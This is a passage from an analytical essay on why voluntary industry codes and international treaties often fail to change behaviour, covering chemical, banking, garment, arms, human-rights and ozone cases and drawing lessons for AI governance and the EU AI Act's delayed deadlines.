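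Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this method didn't deal fully with self-selection. Firms might have joined because they found pollution unusually hard to cut, for example. To address this, they predicted a plant's membership from conditions at the company's other plants. If political pressure in New Jersey pushes Dow Chemical to join, Dow's Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed locally, so any change in its pollution is more likely to come from the code. In their published results for 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out between three and four years of progress.

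The same two researchers found that the code did much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is uncertain. Members probably had more reason to act on advice about accidents than about routine pollution, because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours.

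### What outside certification added

The trade body, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify its members. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that certification began in 2005 and that members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

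Researchers have found no clear benefit from third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they give little support to the idea that audits can make a weak code effective.

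The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but didn't require any particular level of emissions. A company could therefore pass its audit honestly and pollute as much as before, which is a clear case of means-ends decoupling. Certification may also have come too late to add much, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of the code's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

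The code did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the programme began. This is awkward for supporters of self-regulation, because the fear of shared blame had brought the companies together. If a code reduces that fear without reducing pollution, it removes some of the pressure to do better.

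The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions intensity (emissions relative to output) has fallen 39% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that fall is due to Responsible Care.

### The Business Roundtable's new purpose

Responsible Care at least told companies which procedures to adopt. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives of large American companies, made a much vaguer promise. Its members declared a "fundamental commitment" to all their stakeholders, including customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Luca Enriques, an Oxford law professor, told Fortune (2021) that the commitment was too generic to benefit stakeholders.

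Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, examined the documents that guide the boards of more than 100 public companies whose chief executives had signed the statement, looking for evidence that the companies' purpose had changed. Many had updated their governance guidelines since 2019, but they generally hadn't given stakeholders a higher status, and most kept language that put shareholders first. They also continued to tie directors' pay to shareholder value. When shareholders submitted more than 40 proposals asking companies to act on the statement, most of the companies replied that signing it hadn't committed them to any such change, and none accepted that it had.

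Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) had predicted this in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, arguing that relying on corporate leaders to protect stakeholders would be ineffective and could even be counterproductive. According to Fortune (2020), they reasoned that chief executives wouldn't change their behaviour because their incentives hadn't changed. They also found no evidence that companies protected stakeholders more often in states whose laws expressly allowed it.

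Defenders replied to the earlier paper before the review of documents appeared. The Lipton Archive's *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020) points to large investors such as BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard. If the biggest shareholders want companies to look after employees and communities, executives do have an incentive to do so. Defenders can also argue that existing documents allow this, because treating people well makes a company more valuable in the long run.

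That is a reasonable defence of the companies' conduct, but if it is right, the statement changed little. A promise to stakeholders matters most when helping them would cost shareholders money, and the signatories didn't say what they would do in that case. Still, Bebchuk and Tallarita examined documents rather than wages or injuries, so they could have missed companies that treated their workers better without rewriting their guidelines.

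The promise required little, but it still attracted political opponents. In a letter to the Business Roundtable, the State Financial Officers Foundation (2024) complained that the chief executives had "assumed that they knew better" and had listed shareholders last.

### Why the banks left their climate alliance

Banks made a more specific promise and met stronger opposition. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with support from the United Nations Environment Programme. They promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050, set interim targets for 2030 and report their progress every year. The alliance eventually had more than 140 members. Each bank set its own targets, and the alliance had no fines for missing them.

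| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nineteen US state attorneys general demand documents from the six largest American banks |
| November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the presidential election; Texas and ten other states sue three asset managers, alleging that they conspired to reduce coal production |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | The six American banks leave, starting with Goldman Sachs and ending with JPMorgan Chase |
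| January to March 2025 | Large Canadian and Japanese banks leave |
| April 2025 | The remaining members drop the requirement to align with a 1.5°C limit on warming |
| July to August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| October 2025 | The remaining members vote to close the alliance |

Members don't seem to have given up much business, which weakens the most obvious explanation for their leaving, that a bank that turns away an oil company may lose the loan to a rival. *Business as Usual* (2024), a study of bank lending in Europe by Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, found that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut their lending to polluting firms more than other banks had. Large banks and those already lending heavily to polluting industries were more likely to make the commitment, just as dirtier chemical firms had been more likely to make theirs. If American members behaved similarly,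 they had little lost lending to win back by leaving.

Legal pressure better explains why the banks left the alliance in particular. Competitors that agree to restrict supply can break antitrust law, and Republican officials argued that the banks had done something similar by coordinating their climate policies. No court ruled that the alliance was illegal, but a bank could reduce its legal risk by leaving and pursuing a climate target alone, as several said they would. Wells Fargo went further and dropped its own targets for financed emissions in February 2025.

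The election probably best explains why the American banks all left within about a month. The legal threat had existed since 2022, but the banks now faced a hostile federal government as well as hostile states. Political pressure could also become competitive pressure. Texas restricts state business with financial companies that it considers to be boycotting the energy industry, so a member could lose bond work to a rival that had never joined.

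The first departures then made others more likely. When Barclays left, it said that the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work, because most of the global banks had gone. The remaining members were in something like a stag hunt, a situation in which cooperating is worthwhile only if enough others cooperate too.

### A promise that unions could enforce

The Bangladesh Accord was much harder to leave. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered people back to work. Auditors working under a voluntary code had visited at least two of the building's factories, but their audits didn't cover its structure.

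Unions had already been trying to get clothing brands to sign a binding safety agreement. In 2012 PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo signed one that would take effect only once four companies had joined. It still needed two more signatures when the building fell. Within weeks, dozens of brands signed its successor, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and the total later passed 200.

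Several North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, objected to the legal liability and founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Brands and trade unions | Brands only |
| Governing body | Equal numbers of company and union representatives, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | Company representatives and outside directors |
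| Can unions take a brand to arbitration? | Yes, and courts can enforce the award | No |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | Between 600 and 700 |
| Share of identified defects fixed by the end of 2018 | About 90% | 93% |

Both programmes sent engineers to inspect factories, published the results and required repairs. If a factory refused, member brands had to stop buying from it. The Accord also required brands to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs.

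In 2016 two global union federations used the Accord's arbitration clause against two brands, accusing them of doing too little to get suppliers' factories repaired on time. The cases went to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories. The brands' names stayed confidential, so the cases probably did more to warn other signatories than to inform customers.

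It is hard to credit the Accord's success to arbitration alone, because the Alliance reached about the same repair rate without it. But the Alliance's members worked with fewer factories and knew that unions and journalists would compare them with the Accord. Both programmes also reported their own figures, and expelled factories could drop out of the count.

A high repair rate doesn't mean every factory is safe. A factory that fixes 45 of its 50 defects scores 90%, even if one of the remaining five is an overloaded column. Most factories missed their original deadlines, and by 2018 only a minority of those under the Accord had made every repair required by their first inspection. Neither programme set out to raise wages, and subcontractors that brands didn't know about could escape inspection.

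The Accord also depended on permission to operate in Bangladesh. After a long dispute in the country's courts, it handed its local work in 2020 to a new council that includes factory owners as well as brands and unions. In 2021, brands and unions signed a new international agreement that kept binding arbitration.

### What carries over to AI

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical firms or clothing brands. A small group should be easier to monitor, and King and Lenox note that self-regulation reportedly worked well in American nuclear power, which had few companies and a regulator that could punish them. But losing one member also weakens a small group more. The banking alliance lasted nine months after its six largest American members left, whereas a pause among five AI developers might end as soon as one withdrew.

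Harm from AI is harder to see than harm in these other industries. Researchers could test Responsible Care only because a separate law made factories report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the code. AI developers mostly choose what to disclose, which limited even the scores that Wang and colleagues gave them. AI companies also still disagree about what counts as an adequate safeguard, whereas an engineer can identify an overloaded column and say how to fix it.

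AI companies share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes in industries the public considers unsafe or lacking in self-control. An AI code might therefore attract the most members just after an accident, when companies most need to reassure the public. A code without measurable standards could reassure the public without making the next accident less likely.

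The brands that signed the Accord didn't own the dangerous factories, but they could make repairs a condition of their orders, and some of the cost fell on suppliers. AI developers lack that kind of power, and a developer that promises restraint has to slow its own work. The closest parallel would be an agreement among large business customers to buy only from developers that pass independent inspections. However, customers don't always want more caution. The Pentagon, for example, used its buying power to demand fewer limits.

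The right to bring a claim would be easier to copy. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and evaluate compliance impartially. The Accord made some of that pressure contractual by letting unions take brands to arbitration. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul pledge gives anyone a similar right. AI companies could give this right to an employees' group or an independent body, which would need access to test results to know when to bring a claim.

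American antitrust law could be a problem for AI companies too. Developers that agree to delay their models could be accused, as the banks were, of colluding to restrict what they sell. A law requiring the delay would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a public rule instead of making a private agreement.

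## Treaties and declarations between rival states

A legislature can require every company in its country to slow down and punish those that refuse, but nobody has that power over governments. So when rival states promise each other restraint, each has to judge whether the others will comply and what it can do if they don't.

States comply with most of the treaties they sign, and in the early 1990s several scholars concluded from this that enforcement hardly matters. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, weak administration and changes beyond a government's control, and recommended technical help, funding and transparency instead of punishment.

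### Easy treaties and willing signatories

Governments can maintain a good compliance record by signing treaties that ask little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school-board member who finds that the orchestras in her district make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district, although hers have cut rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

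Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many Cold War arms agreements were shallow. A 1972 interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

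Agreements that require larger concessions need stronger enforcement. In the paper's model of a trade agreement, two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each punishes cheating by raising its tariffs again. A 5% cut is stable if the punishment lasts two periods. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting, and under the model's assumptions even a permanent return to high tariffs can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

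The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required much more than most arms agreements, and its signatories cheated. It let them convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

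Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements have worked with little enforcement. The START treaty, for example, cut warheads by about 40%. But it came as the Soviet system was collapsing, so Moscow might have made large cuts anyway. Their measure of depth always depends on a guess about what would have happened without the treaty.

High compliance can also come from a selection effect, as von Stein (2005) argued. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* examines Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, under which countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted these payments in 26% of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%.

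Many countries that signed the treaty had already removed their restrictions. Among eventual signatories, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually urged members to remove their restrictions before signing. After adjusting for hidden differences between signatories and non-signatories, such as a government's belief in open markets, von Stein concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

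Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract willing states and still hold them to their promise when it becomes inconvenient. A government that takes the promise seriously might also change its policy early to make sure it can comply, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement before signing.

Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the statistics. Simmons had earlier estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, while von Stein estimated 13. When they ran von Stein's model with and without the correction for selection, the correction lowered the estimate only from 16 points to 13. Most of the remaining difference came from other choices, especially how each study handled the passage of time.

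Article VIII therefore probably did help some governments resist reimposing restrictions, at least soon after they had lifted them. But nearly all of them had wanted to comply when they signed, so the dispute offers little evidence of how much a treaty can influence a state that doesn't want to comply.

### Human rights, where nobody is racing

Human rights treaties can show whether states break their promises even without a technology race. A government gains no lead over its rivals by torturing its own prisoners, and torture doesn't depend on new technology.

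*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) covers 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had ratified a treaty usually had slightly better records than those that had not. On a scale from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (rampant torture), members of the UN Convention Against Torture averaged 2.70 and other countries 2.76. Governments with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention about 50% of the time, compared with 47% for those in one of the worst categories.

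After controlling for wealth, war, democracy and a country's past record, Hathaway found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practices. Ratification of several treaties was associated with worse practices. Full democracies were a partial exception.

Her explanation is that ratifying a treaty also expresses a position. If other governments reward a state for ratifying and nobody checks its conduct, a repressive state can ratify to relieve pressure for real change. This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described in organisations. It also fits how states treated an optional article of the torture convention that lets other states file complaints. Countries that accepted the article averaged 2.06 on the torture scale, where higher scores mean more torture, against 2.85 for the rest, so the worst offenders mostly avoided this added scrutiny.

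Hathaway didn't claim to have shown that treaties make abuses worse. Governments with bad records may be more eager to ratify them, and observers may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, found by contrast that ratification improves practices on average. She combined statistics with case studies and looked for the cause among people in each country with a stake in the rights concerned. They can use a treaty to hold their government to its promise, through protest or in court. This requires citizens who can organise, which may explain part of the disagreement. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, point to growing evidence that these treaties work best in stable or consolidating democracies and in states with a strong civil society, and that they may fail with the world's worst abusers.

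Even without competition, a government may break its promises simply because keeping them would threaten its hold on power and nobody at home or abroad can punish it for breaking them.

### Submarines, bombers and gas

A state that restrains itself alone has much more to lose in war. In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared three limits on warfare that governments negotiated before the Second World War.

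| Type of warfare | Rule before the war | What the major powers did |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | A treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 required submarines to protect crews and passengers | Germany, Britain and the United States all came to sink ships without warning |
| Bombing of civilians | Jurists drafted rules in 1923, but governments never adopted them as a treaty | Some early restraint gave way to attacks on whole cities |
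| Chemical weapons | The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war | They largely kept gas out of combat with each other |

Legro rated the rules on submarines, bombing and gas by how precise and durable they were and how widely governments accepted them. Only the restraint on gas survived. The submarine rules collapsed, although by his ratings they should have held best and the limits on bombing worst.

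The London Naval Treaty of 1930 clearly barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather allowed and land or another vessel was near. Most of the treaty expired in 1936, but the submarine rules had no end date. The signatories restated them in a protocol that November, and Germany joined within weeks.

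The promise was easy to keep in peacetime, but in war a submarine that surfaced to search a ship gave up its main protection, and the ship might carry a gun or radio the submarine's position. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The submarine's captain apparently mistook the liner for an armed ship, and Germany denied responsibility. Germany then loosened its restrictions on submarine attacks step by step, while Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report any submarine they saw.

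The United States had entered the First World War largely because of Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare. Yet on 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American naval planners had been discussing the option before the attack, so anger doesn't fully explain the order. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

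The United States faced almost no penalty or loss of reputation for the breach, while obeying the rule would have meant giving up one of its navy's most effective weapons. The judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 protocol, but they did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the US Navy fought the same way in the Pacific.

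Legro attributes the pattern to the culture of each armed service, meaning its beliefs about how to fight. The German navy saw submarine attacks on trade as its best hope against Britain. British airmen believed bombing could win a war and had built their force around it. Most armies regarded gas as a nuisance that slowed their own troops. A service trains and buys equipment for the war it believes in, so in a crisis its leaders find some options ready and others neglected. If a treaty does not change those preparations, the state has announced a commitment without putting it into practice.

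Fear of retaliation is the more familiar explanation for the restraint on gas, and it clearly mattered. Many governments had joined the Geneva Protocol while reserving the right to retaliate with gas, which made the ban conditional, and the protocol did not stop them from stockpiling gas for that purpose. The United States had not ratified it, but President Franklin Roosevelt announced in 1943 that the country would use gas only if its enemies did so first. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. The restraint also applied only to combat, and Nazi Germany murdered enormous numbers of prisoners with gas.

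Fear of retaliation can't fully explain the restraint on gas, because bombing cities also invited retaliation and governments did it anyway. The two explanations work best together. Commanders who expected little benefit from gas had no strong reason to risk retaliation, whereas those who thought bombing would be decisive were willing to take that risk. If this is right, a promise not to use a technology is most likely to hold when the people who would use it don't think they need it. That is discouraging for AI, which companies and armed forces increasingly regard as essential.

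### Germs and the ozone layer

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has stricter terms than the Geneva Protocol and bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. But it did not provide for inspectors, and a state that suspected another of cheating could only consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union, one of the three states that held the treaty's official documents, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued.

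The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so its compliance, like the good behaviour of the IMF's signatories, is weak evidence that a treaty changed what a state did. Some former Soviet scientists have said they assumed the Americans were cheating as well, and without verification a state that kept its promise could not prove it.

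Inspection would have been difficult, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Governments negotiated for years over a system of declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI developers could object similarly to inspectors who ask to see their models and code.

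The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave governments reasons to join and to stay. Members had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Without that rule, a factory could have escaped the limits by moving to a country that hadn't joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to pay for a fund that helped them switch to substitutes.

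In terms of the two games described earlier, the trade rule reduced what a state could gain by being the only one not to cooperate, and the fund lowered the cost of cooperating. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on why environmental treaties fail, describes the protocol as a notable exception that phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

In 1996, Downs and colleagues noted that most of the cuts in emissions came before the protocol was ratified, and cited other researchers who thought it had codified reductions that polluters were prepared to make anyway. That may well be true of the original text, which required only a 50% cut in the main chemicals. But governments later agreed to phase them out completely, with the trade rule and the fund to support this deeper commitment. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that deeper cooperation needs more enforcement.

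The protocol also had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. A small number of companies made the chemicals and found affordable substitutes. Scientists can measure the gases in the air wherever a factory releases them. In 2018 they detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the discovery. No instrument can detect a training run from the other side of the world, and a government that slows its AI developers has no substitute product to offer them.

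### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have so far asked very little of each other on AI.

| Document | What it asks of a government | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | To cooperate in identifying the risks of frontier AI and to develop its own policies for them | No |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | To encourage developers to follow voluntary guidance, such as testing for biological threats | No |
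| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | To help work out which risks would be severe enough to need action | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | To support open, inclusive and sustainable AI | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | To support voluntary cooperation on the benefits and safety of AI | No |
| Council of Europe convention, open for signature since September 2024 | To make sure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify it, once it is in force |

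The Bletchley Declaration is notable mainly because both the United States and China signed it and because it warned of "catastrophic" harm. But a government could comply by attending meetings and writing whatever policy it liked. Compliance with such a text would be close to perfect and would reveal almost nothing about whether governments would keep a more demanding commitment.

In the Seoul statement, ministers came closer to a verifiable promise. They aimed to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contained no such thresholds.

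The United States and Britain refused to sign even that statement. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, counts the refusal as part of a broader retreat and quotes Vice President JD Vance, who complained at the summit of "hand-wringing about safety". Britain said instead that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. A government may therefore refuse to sign because it wants less safety policy or because it wants more serious policy. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but that text relied on voluntary initiatives, so the endorsement is weak evidence that the US position had changed.

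Changes in the G7's language are easier to follow, because this group of rich democracies has issued statements on AI since 2016. In the early ones, the group mostly welcomed the technology but mentioned bias, accountability and misuse. After the release of ChatGPT, it wrote the Hiroshima code, which a former White House adviser said was "built heavily upon" the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration. In 2024 the G7 still gave risks and benefits similar attention. The leaders did not use the word "safety" in their 2025 statement on AI and prosperity, and their main concerns were the strain on power grids and missing out on the technology.

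A statement about prosperity naturally emphasizes benefits, and no government broke a promise by signing it. But Kraus finds a similar shift in other forums. In the summary of its 2025 plan for adopting new technology, NATO wrote of the need to "win the technology adoption race" and accepted some procedural risks as part of moving quickly.

Kraus attributes the shift partly to the Trump administration, which wanted to beat China and disliked foreign regulation of American companies. But France had changed its position earlier. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, and about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral". France's reversal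 is some of the better evidence that competition changed a government's position, because France now had a contender of its own, although lobbying by larger companies may also have mattered.

### The Council of Europe's exemption

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, negotiated the only treaty among these documents. A state that ratifies it must adopt or keep laws and other measures to protect human rights from harmful uses of AI, give people a way to complain, and report to the other members on what it has done. The treaty has no court or penalties of its own, so outside pressure would come mainly from the other members. Citizens might add pressure at home, as Simmons would expect.

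The Council of Europe's AI convention is narrow in scope where rivalry between states is strongest. It does not cover national defence, and members do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still respect international law and the member's own democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet in use is largely exempt, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

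A state must apply the convention's principles to its own public authorities, but it can choose to deal with private companies through other measures. The United States, which signed in 2024, had sought exemptions for private companies, according to Kraus. Signing also doesn't oblige a state to carry out a treaty it hasn't ratified.

The convention doesn't clearly cover either of the uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon. It excludes autonomous weapons because they are a matter of national defence. A government could defend mass surveillance of its own citizens as a national security activity, and it would be the first to judge whether that was true.

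The exemption is defensible on practical grounds, because governments rarely let foreigners examine their intelligence work, and several would probably have stayed out of a treaty that required it. Negotiators could have written a stricter convention with fewer members, but they chose one that more states could sign. China took no part in the negotiations and has discussed AI with the United States separately, so even a stricter text would not have bound the two main rivals to each other.

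## Does technology outrunning institutions explain the gap?

Companies and governments often explain failed promises more simply, by saying that AI changes faster than the institutions meant to govern it. If that is the main cause, competition matters less than it has seemed so far, because a promise written for last year's models would fail even if whoever made it had no rivals.

### A century of the same complaint

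The American sociologist William Ogburn argued in 1922 that laws and customs often trail the material conditions they are supposed to fit, a delay he called cultural lag. His main example was industrial accidents in the United States. He estimated that by 1850–70 machinery was injuring enough workers to justify laws that compensated them automatically, but most industrial states had no such law until about 1915. Until then, injured workers had to sue their employers, and many got nothing.

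Ogburn didn't attribute this half-century delay to ignorance, since Germany had adopted the remedy in 1884 and Americans could have copied it. He pointed out that such laws helped one group while others bore the cost, and thought they would probably have come sooner if everyone had faced the same danger. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the idea of cultural lag as subjective. To measure how late a law came, someone first has to decide when it was due.

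In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described a dilemma about timing. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then some groups have gained an interest in the technology and obstruct controls. Collingridge also named competition as one reason technologies become hard to change.

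The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the institutions meant to govern it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) argued that technology is accelerating while the law is, if anything, slowing down because of gridlocked legislatures and slow courts. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

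These arguments combine the claims that rules become obsolete, that evidence arrives too late, and that the distance between technology and law keeps growing. Each claim needs a separate test, because a rule can still make sense when evidence is late, and an obsolete rule may be easy to replace.

Anthropic's experience supports the first two claims. Its quick biology tests stopped being informative as its models improved, and laboratory trials were too slow to replace them.

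Companies can also cause such delays. If OpenAI cut some testing to less than a week, as the Financial Times reported, evidence of dangers that take longer to find would arrive late partly because of the company's own schedule.

The claim that institutions keep falling further behind technology is the hardest to test, because there is no obvious unit for measuring the lag. A broadly worded law may also cover inventions that its drafters never imagined. For instance, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under a ban on unfair business practices that is much older than the state's AI law.

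### Measured progress and the AI Act

The timetable of the EU's AI Act can be compared with measured progress in AI. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that the European Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021 and that it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Lawmakers staggered its duties over the following years, with 2 August 2026 as the general date of application.

METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The table shows these estimates for leading models alongside steps in the law's history.

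| Date | Step in the AI Act | Leading model | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Council and Parliament agree on the law | GPT-4, released that March | 3.5 minutes |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | GPT-5 | About 3.5 hours |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the high-risk duties | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5.3 hours |
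| May 2026 | Council and Parliament agree on the delay | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

The task length doubled about eight times in the three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

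The delay mainly affects "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Developers of these systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than the original deadline of 2 August 2026. If task length doubles every four months, it would double four times in that period, a 16-fold increase. If models could handle a 12-hour task at the original deadline, they could handle a 192-hour task, almost five working weeks, by the new one. For AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, the deadline moves 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028, which allows three doublings, or an eightfold increase.

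These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. At 89 days, task length would grow about 44-fold over the 16 months, but at 196 days it would grow less than sixfold. All of these figures also assume that the trend continues until the end of 2027.

METR's measure has other limits. A model that succeeds half the time may be far too unreliable to work unsupervised. The tasks are mostly well-defined software problems that a computer can score, so the results may not carry over to jobs that involve working with colleagues or following unclear instructions. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut recent models' results by up to 20%. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't say with much confidence how far the newest models have moved ahead.

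The 16-fold increase in task length shows only how much the technology may change while the duties are on hold. It doesn't mean that AI becomes 16 times more dangerous or the law 16 times more outdated. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants, for example, does the same harm whether or not another model can write software for a week.

### Why the EU delayed the high-risk duties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the new dates. In its introduction, lawmakers gave two reasons for the delay: the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with an initial deadline of 30 April 2025. The standards bodies started more than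 a year before the AI Act entered into force but still didn't finish in time.

Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the delay was inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the original date. His view supports the pacing argument's claim that institutions are slow. But it doesn't show that AI had outgrown the duties, and lawmakers didn't give that as a reason for the delay.

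Competition may have contributed too. One stated goal of the Omnibus was to make Europe more competitive. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions media reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules, and that Washington had raised concerns. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, denied that the EU was "backing down from the rules".

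The changes to the AI Act's text were mixed. Lawmakers relaxed companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and narrowed the definition of a safety component. But the Council and Parliament restored a registration duty for systems that developers consider exempt from the high-risk category. They also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, a use that had spread since the original law passed. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels mostly gained time.

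Some parts of the AI Act also kept to their timetables better than others. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that developers of general-purpose models have had to follow the Act's rules since August 2025, and that the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. METR measures the progress of these models. If the speed of the technology were the main obstacle, these duties would probably have been delayed first. The EU instead postponed the duties on uses such as recruitment and lending, because those duties depended more on missing standards and national authorities.

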